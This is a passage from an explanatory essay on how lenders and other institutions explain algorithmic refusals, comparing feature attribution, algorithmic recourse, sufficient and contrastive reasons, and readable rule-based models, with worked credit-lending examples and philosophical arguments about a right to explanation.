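These percentages show how much a test can overstate success by assuming that everyone can change the same things. They do not estimate how many real borrowers lack recourse, because Budde and colleagues simulated the personal limits. In another simulation, race had no effect on any feature or on creditworthiness, but white applicants were more likely to be able to change their income and savings. This produced gaps between racial groups in the effort recourse required, which a test without personal limits would have missed.

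### How recourse can raise a classifier's error

Even if people follow the advice and the lender honours it, they may default on the resulting loans. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as others with their new features. In the "defiant" case, their chance of repaying stays the same.

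Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of repaying, so refusing them is a mistake 10% of the time. Recourse then moves the applicant to the boundary between refusal and approval, where the predicted chance of repaying is 50%. Approving them is now a mistake 50% of the time in the compliant case, where their actual chance of repaying rises to 50%, and 90% of the time in the defiant case, where it stays at 10%. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the overall error rate rises in both cases whenever some refused people take up recourse.

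The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The classifier already makes as few errors as possible, and both kinds of error count equally.
- People at the boundary are exactly as likely to repay as not.
- Larger changes cost more, so the cheapest change takes a person only as far as the boundary.

In an example with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.31 in the compliant case and to 0.5 in the defiant case. Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to classifiers that are only close to optimal. They also tested ten classifiers on three synthetic datasets and three real ones, assuming the compliant case. The error rate rose in most tests, but on one synthetic dataset it fell from 0.52 to 0.36 for a linear classifier that suited the data badly. On census data, it fell from 0.15 to 0.05 for one combination of classifier and recourse method.

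The assumption about the boundary matters a great deal for lending. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a good loan will set its threshold well above 50%. Suppose it requires a 90% chance of repayment. Refusing an applicant with a 60% chance is probably a mistake, but if the applicant really improves to 90%, approving them is fairly safe, so the expected error falls. A higher error rate is also an incomplete measure of harm, because in the compliant case people's chances of repaying really do improve, although more of them end up with loans they cannot repay. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions might change if lenders and applicants weighed errors differently.

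A lender that expects people to use recourse can also tighten its threshold in advance, so that the same people get loans as before. In the defiant case, the lender's error rate then stays the same and the applicants' effort achieves nothing. In the compliant case, errors can fall, because some borrowers whom the lender would otherwise have approved straight away must first become safer.

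## Why true reasons can fail as advice

The refused applicant's 45% debt ratio is a true reason for the refusal, but if the applicant treats it as advice and just pays off debts, they will be refused again because of their short credit history. The reasons for a decision differ from the changes that would reverse it, although a precise logical relation connects them.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

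Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a model κ that gives the decision c to a person with features v. A set of features S guarantees the decision if:

κ(x) = c for every x that matches v on S

A sufficient reason, as before, is such a set with no feature to spare. A set of features C can reverse the decision if:

κ(x) ≠ c for at least one x that matches v outside C

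A set of features C is a contrastive explanation if changing those features can reverse the decision and no smaller set within C is enough to do so. It lists the features that have to change, but not their new values.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the full list of sufficient reasons for a decision determines the full list of contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Every contrastive explanation contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason, and removing any feature from it would leave at least one of those reasons unrepresented. The same holds with the two terms swapped. They derived this from 1980s work on fault diagnosis. A contrastive explanation must include a feature from every sufficient reason because any reason whose features all stay the same still guarantees the refusal. Conversely, if a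 set of features includes at least one from every sufficient reason, the features outside the set cannot guarantee the refusal, so some new values for the set would lead to approval.

The applicant's sufficient reasons are {debt} and {history}, so the only contrastive explanation is {debt, history}, meaning that both must change to reverse the decision. If a lender refuses only people with both problems, the only sufficient reason is {debt, history}, and changing either one is enough to reverse the decision, so the contrastive explanations are {debt} and {history}.

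Each problem had a Shapley value of 0.5 under both lenders. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. When the output is yes or no, v(S) in the Shapley formula is the probability that the decision stays the same if the features in S are fixed and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is an average of the changes in that probability when the feature is added to S, so it does not show which sets of features make the decision certain.

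*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* states as a corollary that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. A true reason in this sense is therefore always part of some remedy, though other features may have to change too. The person may also be unable to carry out that remedy, because the definitions allow features to take any value, including a lower age. If even one sufficient reason consists entirely of facts the person cannot change, nothing they do will reverse the decision.

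A contrastive explanation also leaves out what has to stay the same. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a guarantor or who has both a steady job and a long credit history, and an applicant has only the job. A long history would be enough if the applicant kept the job, while a guarantor would be enough with or without it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, from whose work this example is adapted, propose explanations that list both the features to change and the features to keep, so that approval is certain and not merely possible.

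### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats reason codes and counterfactuals together because both mention a few features and leave out the rest. But the two serve different goals. The methods that US guidance suggests for finding principal reasons identify the features on which an applicant falls furthest below an average, which may be the hardest to improve. A counterfactual gives the easiest way across the threshold, so it might hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race.

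Barocas and colleagues argue that both kinds of explanation rely on four assumptions:

- Changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender uses income and length of employment, and advises an applicant to raise their income. Moving to a better-paid job would reset the length of employment, and the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a raise would improve both features, so a smaller raise might be enough.
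- The data provide a common scale for different features. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. The two could then give the same person different advice.
- The features matter only for this decision. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would pay a high price for following advice to stay in the same job.
- The model is stable, gives a yes-or-no answer, and responds to each feature in one direction. A model might instead favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. And advice on how to get a high-interest loan may be useless to someone who wants a low rate.

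A lender could tailor its advice by learning more about applicants' lives, but they would lose some privacy. It could offer many options or let applicants experiment with the model, but they might then learn enough to reconstruct it. If the lender chooses the advice itself, it could steer applicants toward the interest rate that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

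These arguments identify ways for an explanation to mislead, but not how often it happens.

### How often the listed features could change the outcome

Cheon and colleagues measured this for lending models. Their responsiveness score for feature j is the probability that a random change to that feature leads to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) contains every change the person can make through feature j, along with each change's side effects on other features. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

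For the refused applicant, debt and history both score 0, because fixing either one alone is not enough. If the lender refused only people with both problems, both scores would be above 0. Responsiveness scores therefore differ between the two lenders, although Shapley values do not. But if every feature scores 0, the person may need to change several things at once or may have no way to get approved, and a further check is needed to find out which.

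Cheon and colleagues trained three types of model on three public credit datasets. For each refused person, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, as a lender might in a refusal letter. They then checked whether changing any one of those features could lead to approval. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, as percentages of refused people.

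| Dataset | No way to approval | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No responsive feature in SHAP list | No responsive feature in LIME list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% | 65.5% |

Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of refused people in the FICO data had no single change that would work. But among the 41% who did have one, the SHAP list included such a change for only about 55%. The test is also strict. It counts a list as a failure even if it correctly names two features that must change together, so the refused applicant's list would fail.

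Leaving out features that nobody can change helped only partly. On the FICO data, 70.3% of the SHAP lists still had no responsive feature. In one case from the Give Me Some Credit data, the four features with the highest SHAP scores included age, which the person could not change, and credit utilisation, which the person could change without affecting the decision. The only two features that could have led to approval, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, were missing from the list.

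Even a responsive feature can mislead if the letter does not say how far, or in which direction, to change it. One person who was using 99% of their available credit could get approved by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. For one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100, the only change to income that worked was a cut of at least $581, although Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would ever reward a lower income. Both results come from a model trained for the study using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A lender can rule out such patterns with the monotonicity constraints described earlier.

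The figures for people who have a way to get approved are best cases, because Cheon and colleagues excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as getting younger. They did not exclude changes that a particular person could not afford.

Attributions sometimes point to a useful change. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME scores with counterfactual recommendations for one insurance policyholder. Basement type had the largest score under both methods, and three of the four recommendations changed it. But the policyholder could not change six of the ten features in each list, or could not know them before a loss. The SHAP scores of the other four added up to about −0.002, although the recommendations would have cut the predicted loss ratio from 0.40 to between 0.17 and 0.34. SHAP compares the building's prediction with an average prediction, not with the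 prediction for the same building after alterations.

### Fixed predictions

A prediction is fixed if nothing the person can do will change it. Cheon and colleagues show how this can happen in a small dataset with two features, being 60 or older and having at least $60,000 in savings. The most accurate model approves only people under 60 with enough savings, because most people in the other three groups failed to repay. Low savings are a sufficient reason for refusing a 65-year-old with $20,000, since the model refuses anyone with less than $60,000. But the person's age is also sufficient, so saving more will not help.

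Fixed predictions were common in some of the lending models. They affected 53.1% of refused people with XGBoost on the FICO data, but 0.2% with a random forest on the Give Me Some Credit data.

Checking people one at a time can miss fixed predictions, which people have no way to change. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search instead for whole groups in which everyone has a fixed prediction. They compared this method with checking each person in the training data, using a model trained on the FICO data. The comparison covered 155 groups defined by characteristics that people cannot change. The individual checks found no fixed predictions in 91.6% of the groups, but only 54.2% were actually free of them.

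Lawless and colleagues examined a risk score that Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing. They found two groups, defined by age and sex, that could never be rated low-risk, whatever their criminal history. They also cite a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that prevented young patients from receiving a transplant, however ill they were.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, extended the search to models of any type by testing random samples of possible changes. If at least 1% of changes work, the chance that 299 random ones all fail is below 5%. They trained a model to predict rearrest from the records of 29,400 people in New York State. Of those it predicted would be rearrested, 17.3% had fixed predictions, even though the possible changes included clearing past arrests and joining more programmes. Age at release and a record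 of drug abuse were the main causes. The result depends on what the researchers assumed people could change, so they recommend repeating such tests under other plausible assumptions.

When applicants can do nothing to change a prediction, Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. Withholding it would avoid giving applicants false hope, but Barocas and colleagues point out that people may need to know that a refusal depended on something outside their control in order to contest it.

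### Why similar people may get different advice

A person can also read an attribution as advice on which way to change each feature, raising those with positive numbers and lowering those with negative ones. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method recourse sensitive if following this advice leads to the desired result whenever the person can reach it. They call a method robust if small differences between people never cause sudden jumps in the attribution. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a model with a smoothly varying output for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

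One feature, x, and a U-shaped score, x², are enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose people can move x by at most 2 and need to raise their score by at least 2. Moving left works for anyone at 0.5 or below, and moving right works for anyone at −0.5 or above. To point people in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.5 and positive above 0.5. If it changes without a jump, it has to equal 0 somewhere in between. An attribution of 0 gives no direction, even though everyone in that middle stretch could succeed by moving either way.

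Fokkema and colleagues also tested a system that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, a version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. A user who took these scores as advice would brighten the whole picture, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

The theorem allows robust advice for some models, including those whose approved profiles form a convex region. In such a region, every profile on a straight line between two approved ones is also approved. Each refused applicant then has a single closest approved profile, and similar applicants have similar ones. The refused applicant's lender is an example, since it approves everyone with a debt ratio of at most 40% and a history of at least 24 months.

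A lender that refuses only people with both problems has an L-shaped approved region, which is not convex. On the scale used earlier, where 5 percentage points of debt count the same as 12 months of history, the applicant is equally far from both solutions, cutting debts and waiting. Someone with the same history and a 44% debt ratio would be told to cut debts, and someone at 46% would be told to wait.

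Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several attributions at once, so that both applicants would see both options. Another possibility is to explain the decision through a more abstract feature. For the profile picture, this could be the contrast, which has to increase. If neither is possible, they would put recourse ahead of robustness. That seems right for these two applicants, since each piece of advice would work, though the difference in advice might look unfair if they compared letters.

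Attributions can also change when the model changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, complete and stable across models. A lender that retrains its model might therefore give the same applicant a different main reason.

### What the gap implies

Attribution cannot replace recourse, because a feature's high attribution score does not show that changing the feature would help. Recourse cannot replace attribution either, because it may leave out the features that counted most. And when nothing a person can do would change a refusal, there is no recourse to report, even though the refusal still has reasons.

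Still, an applicant may not need feature attribution or algorithmic recourse. If the lender stated both sufficient reasons for the refusal and its two limits, the applicant could work out what to change. But for a black box with dozens of features, a full list of sufficient reasons could be far too long to read, and advice on what to change might be the only practical help.

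## Whether an explanation must help the person change the outcome

Some philosophers argue that institutions owe the people they refuse a way to get a better decision. This claim is about fair treatment rather than what counts as an explanation.

### Recourse and the ability to plan

The fullest moral case for recourse comes from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

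1. People make long-term plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family.
2. Such planning makes sense only if people can trust that they will be able to put setbacks right.
3. Algorithms and bureaucracies make many of the decisions on which these plans depend, and some of those decisions are unfavourable.
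4. After a refusal, a person can plan the next step only if they know what it would take to get a better decision.
5. Anyone may face a refusal at some point, so people need a standing assurance that they can get such decisions reversed, and not just good luck in one case.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that institutions should build recourse into their systems. The last step of their argument uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which delivers a benefit across many possible circumstances. Friends, for example, favour each other even when it becomes inconvenient. To show how one setback leads to others, they cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another. They add a second argument for readers who base ethics on human dignity, which in the tradition of Immanuel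 Kant involves choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life. Both require planning.

The fourth step is the most important, but it doesn't require personal advice if the applicant knows the lender's limits. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also use "recourse" in a broad sense that includes appeals against decisions based on wrong data. Their sample notice describes a profile that would have succeeded and includes instructions for appealing, for people who already fit it, and a deadline for everyone else to make the changes. Anyone who makes the changes by the deadline should get the loan, even if the lender's model has since changed. Much of what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask for therefore concerns how the lender behaves after the refusal, and they accept that an explanation need not provide recourse.

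### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from explanation instead. On this account, people have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, if nothing else protects that interest as well, and if the cost is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities:

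- Representation is the ability to make one's interests and values known to those who set the rules.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.
- Agency is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to the rules in order to reach one's goals.

These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who took personality tests for a number of low-skill jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known how to interpret the score. They would also have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant.

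Only agency concerns changing a future outcome, and even for that Vredenburgh does not ask for recourse in the technical sense. Vredenburgh thinks people should get the rules and general knowledge of what causes the outcomes that the rules reward, and distinguishes this knowledge from counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs. Fully personalised explanations would usually cost too much, because institutions would have to collect extensive data about each person. Vredenburgh instead proposes high-level descriptions of the rules and free access to experts, like caseworkers in a welfare office. The refused applicant would then learn the two limits and the reasons for them, and could ask an expert how to meet them.

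The case for more personal help is stronger where people's prospects depend more on credit. But Vredenburgh thinks that if people have very few ways to get something they need, it may be better to create more ways than to give everyone costly advice.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject most versions of such a right as unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to protect what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify a right. Behm's case suggests a difficulty with this reply, since people who receive no explanation often cannot tell whether theirs is one of the rare cases.

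### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) oppose the view that actionable explanations are ethically preferable to others, which they call the recourse-first view. Their main worry comes from the number of possible counterfactuals. With 20 features, there are 1,350 ways to pick one, two or three to change, before anyone decides how far to change each. Many of these changes may reverse the decision, so somebody has to choose which to report.

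Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the choice of counterfactual to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. A lender could search through the counterfactuals until it found one that left out an embarrassing feature, or give the applicant one counterfactual and the regulator another. Each statement could be true, yet the selection would mislead. This can happen unintentionally, because developers who tailor explanations to what users want to hear also discard unwelcome information. Asking for actionable explanations adds to the danger, because what a person can feasibly do is often a matter of judgement.

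Recourse can also shift responsibility. Suppose a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used flammable materials that broke safety rules. Suppose also that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could act on that information in their next flat, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that a bank does something similar when it makes a biased refusal and then advises the applicant on how to change.

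Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the objection that recourse burdens individuals and distracts from deeper problems, and reply that society can work on both. They add that wealthy and well-connected people already have recourse, for example by paying a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and that they want to distribute it more fairly. This is a good argument for offering advice, but it does not justify giving advice instead of the reasons for the decision.

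Sullivan and Kasirzadeh instead propose an "understanding-first" approach. The lender would always give the core reasons for a decision, whether or not anyone could act on them. It could add advice, but should call it a recommendation. Developers would publish in advance their criteria for selecting explanations, as scientists preregister a study, and keep to them even when users disliked the results.

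Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not provide a method for finding the core reasons. They mention possible signs, such as a feature's causal role, its importance across many people, or how close a counterfactual is to the person's actual situation. These signs can point to different features, so a lender would still have some room to choose. A lender could also manipulate feature attribution in a similar way, by trying several comparison groups and reporting the most convenient result, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest that hacking is peculiar to counterfactuals. Some decisions, like the one about the applicant with high debts and a short history, have no single core reason.

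### Recourse as recommendation

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse should be grouped with systems that recommend films or news, which pick a few useful options from a long list. Advice can help a person change a decision without explaining it, if it leaves out something the person cannot change that mattered more than the features it mentions. Presenting such advice as an explanation can hide a model's bias.

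If recourse is a recommendation, it needs its own standard, which Sullivan and Verreault-Julien take from the capability approach. This approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, assesses people's lives by what they are really free to do and be. Two people with the same resources may differ in this freedom because of a disability, discrimination or family demands, so a good recommendation has to be one that the person receiving it can follow. For example, two applicants who earn $4,000 a month might both be told to raise their income to $4,500, but only the one without a child to look after may be able to take extra shifts.

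A lender rarely knows what an applicant is able to do, so it should offer options that differ in how long they take and what resources they require. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite a survey in which only 16 of 60 recourse methods tried to make their recommendations diverse. They are also wary of letting a system decide that an option is too hard, because people may then give up on something they could have done. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, by contrast, worry that very demanding advice will make people blame themselves for failing to follow it. They suggest describing the easiest route but warning that it may be too demanding, which leaves the choice to the applicant.

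### Three objections to providing recourse

Zhong and colleagues, who developed a way to explain refusals using rules, deliberately left recourse out of it. Their first objection is that lenders often cannot give good advice. Loan decisions typically depend on credit history and job status, which they say applicants generally cannot change. Even where change is possible, a bank does not know how hard it would be for a particular person to find a better-paid job.

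The point about costs is strong, but the claim about fixed features goes too far. In Cheon and colleagues' tests, most people refused by the logistic regression models had some way to get approved, at least in principle.

Their second objection is that telling a person which feature to change to reverse a decision also reveals that the model uses that feature. Competitors could collect many such answers to copy the model. Zhong and colleagues fear that lenders would then go back to black boxes with unfaithful explanations.

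Zhong and colleagues say that people can use their explanations to improve their situation, but secrecy also makes it harder to see how. To protect the model, they add true but unnecessary facts. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the letter might give the reason as an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or under. This explanation is faithful by their definition, because the model does refuse everyone who fits that description. Yet a 19-year-old could wrongly conclude that waiting two years would help.

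Finally, they argue that laws require explanations but not recourse. Even if that is correct, it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument, which is about a lender's moral duties rather than its legal ones.

### A refusal based on a fact nobody can change

Suppose a lender refuses everyone aged 60 or over and tells a 65-year-old applicant that this is why they were refused. The rule and the applicant's age settle the decision. If an explanation had to help the person change the outcome, this refusal would have no explanation, which is hard to accept when its cause is simple and the applicant knows it.

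The applicant can also use the information to correct a wrong date of birth, challenge the age limit, or try another lender. If they were saving money in the hope of qualifying, they can stop. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that people plan better when they know which possibilities are closed to them.

Defenders of recourse can accept all of this, and their best reply is that the applicant still lacks something important, however good the explanation. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest counting how often even the easiest route to approval is too burdensome, since a high number would indicate a need for deeper reform. On this view, the lack of recourse is a fault in the lending system that a better-worded letter would not fix.

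### Advice that hides the main reason

In an example from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. It would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. Age counted most, but the bank mentions only debt and income, because the applicant can change those. The applicant could follow this advice and get the loan without the bank telling them that age mattered.

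A points system can show what the advice leaves out. Say the bank requires 100 points and an ideal applicant scores 135. This applicant loses 30 points for age, 15 for debt and 10 for income, which leaves 80. Without the age penalty, the score would be 110. Fixing both debt and income would raise the score from 80 to 105, but fixing only one would not be enough.

The refusal then has two sufficient reasons, age with debt and age with income. Only age belongs to both. If the ideal applicant is the reference and the attribution is for the decision itself, the Shapley values are 2/3 for age and 1/6 each for debt and income.

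The advice is therefore true, and it includes part of each sufficient reason. It is good advice but an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the bank would have approved a younger person with the same debt and income. Someone who asked why the bank refused them would probably conclude that only their finances mattered.

A defender could reply that any true counterfactual gives some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that, by this standard, the missing fountains would help explain the fire, and that real understanding requires grasping the main factors. More practically, the defender could reply that the applicant may care more about getting the loan than about knowing the reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to such advice, provided it comes with the core reason. Including that reason here would take one more sentence, but the bank might still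 prefer to leave it out, because the age penalty could give the applicant grounds to contest the decision.

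## Explaining a decision by the rule or the similar case behind it

If people can read a lender's model, the lender can explain a refusal by quoting the rule that produced it. The bank advised the 65-year-old only about debt and income, but any such rule would have mentioned age, because every sufficient reason for the refusal included it. Quoting the rule is the most direct technical alternative to feature attribution and algorithmic recourse because it gives neither scores nor advice.

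### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS shows what this would look like. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
- of any age, with more than three prior offences

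The model predicts an arrest for anyone who matches one of its rules and no arrest for everyone else. Suppose a 22-year-old has two prior offences. The rule about people aged 21 to 23 determines the prediction, and anyone can check that it does. The rule doesn't show whether age or criminal record counted more. It also doesn't give the person a useful way to change the prediction, because they can't erase the offences and can only wait to turn 24.

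An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Such searches can be very slow, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data used here.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. A limited dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, which together form a "Rashomon set". The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, someone still has to find the simple model.

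Readable models have practical advantages too. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

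### How accurate readable models are

Zhong and colleagues compared a rule model with two kinds of black-box model on three credit datasets. The table shows the share of test cases each model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Rule model | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| German credit | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| Kaggle loan approvals | 0.844 | 0.802 | 0.833 |

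The paper describes the rule model's performance as comparable to that of the black boxes, but on the FICO data it would make 12 to 17 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Its lead on the Kaggle data is weak evidence because that test set had only 96 people.

Hyundai Capital, a South Korean lender, uses rules of this kind for real loans. *A Submodular Optimization Approach to Accountable Loan Approval* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a list of rules, each using at most four features, and the company declines anyone who meets at least one of them. In a test on later customers, every method rejected about 10% of applicants. The rules caught 66.2% of the customers who later fell seriously behind on their payments, compared with 65.7% for XGBoost, 66.3% for a neural network and 52.2% for the analysts' earlier handwritten rules.

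The system covered all customer segments by November 2022. Delinquency fell overall but rose by two percentage points among customers with credit scores below 700. The rise worried the risk analysts, so the company added rules that use more traditional measures.

Recent results from other fields are mixed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that a readable model performed as well as nine alternatives, including large pretrained networks. That model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while one of the networks took 19 minutes. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that beat standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested, but only matched logistic regression on credit data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found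 that the methods designed to produce very simple models take much longer to train.

Very short rules can also be a poor fit for lending. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) objects that they ignore most of an applicant's credit history and give a yes or no when a loan officer wants an estimate of risk. On the FICO data, one set of short rules had an AUC of about 0.62, compared with about 0.80 for a readable model that adds up points. Converting the points model into rules, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, may produce a rule with a condition for every feature, which would be faithful to the model but far too long for a refusal letter.

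### Quoting a rule while protecting the model

Zhong and colleagues designed their method, Faithful Defense, for lenders that want to keep their models secret. It works as follows:

1. The lender turns every feature into yes-or-no conditions, such as "debt payments above 40% of income" or "age under 30".
2. Its model is a decision set, a collection of rules that each join one or more conditions with "and". The lender refuses anyone who meets at least one rule.
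3. For each refused person, the method picks a rule that the person meets.
4. It then adds other conditions that are true of the person, up to a set limit. It chooses the ones that leave as few people as possible in the lender's data who fit the whole description.
5. If an explanation that the lender has already issued also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing more.

The fourth step relies on a broad definition of faithfulness. An explanation with the set of conditions e is faithful to a rule with the set of conditions r as long as r ⊆ e, meaning that the explanation must include every condition in the rule but may include others.

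The lender that refused the applicant has a decision set with two rules, one about debt and one about credit history. Suppose the applicant is 27, 400 people in the lender's data have debt payments above 40% of income, and 90 of them are under 30. If the lender gives only the debt rule, a competitor who sees the letter learns how the lender treats all 400 people, but if the lender adds "age under 30", the competitor learns only how it treats those 90.

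To test the protection, Zhong and colleagues simulated attackers who sent up to 2,000 invented applications and trained a copy of the model on the answers. On the FICO and German credit data, the copies were usually less accurate when the lender used Faithful Defense than when it quoted the rule alone or added conditions at random. In some tests, Faithful Defense's explanations helped attackers little more than no explanation did. The advantage was less clear on the small Kaggle dataset.

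After about 1,000 applications, LIME sometimes protected the model from copying slightly better than the faithful explanations did, because attackers could build the faithful explanations directly into their copies, whereas LIME's were often wrong. When Zhong and colleagues used the explanations to predict decisions for other people, LIME's marked 19.78% of approved people in the FICO data and 15.71% in the German data as refused, while the faithful ones marked none.

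### Conditions that played no part

The rule "debt above 40% and age under 30" counts as a faithful explanation of why the lender refused the applicant, even though age played no part in the decision. People usually assume a reason includes only what mattered, so the applicant might wrongly accuse the lender of age discrimination.

Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its debt rule in two, one for people under 30 and one for everyone else. The explanation would then match one of the model's rules word for word, but the decisions would be the same and age would still make no difference to anyone's result. A lender can therefore write irrelevant facts into a rule, so quoting the rule accurately does not guarantee that everything in it mattered.

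Without the length limit, the definition would allow a lender to give the applicant's entire file as its explanation. This would count as faithful, because everyone with an identical file gets the same decision, but it would explain almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice warning the applicant about reasons the lender left out, but not about conditions the lender added.

"Debt above 40%" is a sufficient reason for the refusal, but the version that adds age is not, because the refusal follows without the age condition. The longer statement is therefore accurate but misleading as an explanation. The debt rule alone would be a better explanation, but it would reveal more of the model.

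Explanations can also include irrelevant conditions by accident. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) studies decision trees, which apply a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. The usual explanation of a decision is the path of test results that led to it. Suppose the lender's tree tests debt first, and tests credit history only if debt is at most 40%. For someone with debts of 35% and a 12-month history, the explanation would be "debt at most 40% and history under 24 months", although the short history alone was enough for the decision.

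Izza and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for some rules. If any one of m conditions is enough for a result, every tree that represents the rule exactly still has a path with all m conditions. In published trees optimised for simplicity, between 55% and 75% of paths contained unnecessary features, which made up as much as 60% of a path. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees don't deserve their reputation for interpretability if that means giving short explanations. However, their algorithms remove the unnecessary conditions in negligible time, so a lender that uses a tree can easily check its reasons before sending them.

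### Whether naming features is attribution

If a rule counts as a feature attribution because it in effect scores the features it uses 1 and the others 0, then so does almost any explanation that mentions a fact about the applicant. A critic could use such a broad definition to argue that explanations need attribution, but the claim would then be nearly trivial and would not support SHAP or LIME in particular.

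Unlike attribution scores, a rule also gives the limit that the applicant exceeded and shows whether one condition was enough or several had to hold together. Zhong and colleagues left Shapley values out of their experiments because, they say, an applicant learns little more from a list of scores than that "some of your features are more important than others".

Rule-based explanations assign no weights to features because the rules have none. If a rule requires both high debts and a short history, neither condition matters more than the other. A ranking can still emerge over many decisions. In the experiments, one type of attacker counted how often each feature appeared in the explanations and treated the most frequent ones as the most important. That count describes the model's overall behavior, and a person with a single refusal letter could not calculate it.

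### Short explanations of complicated models

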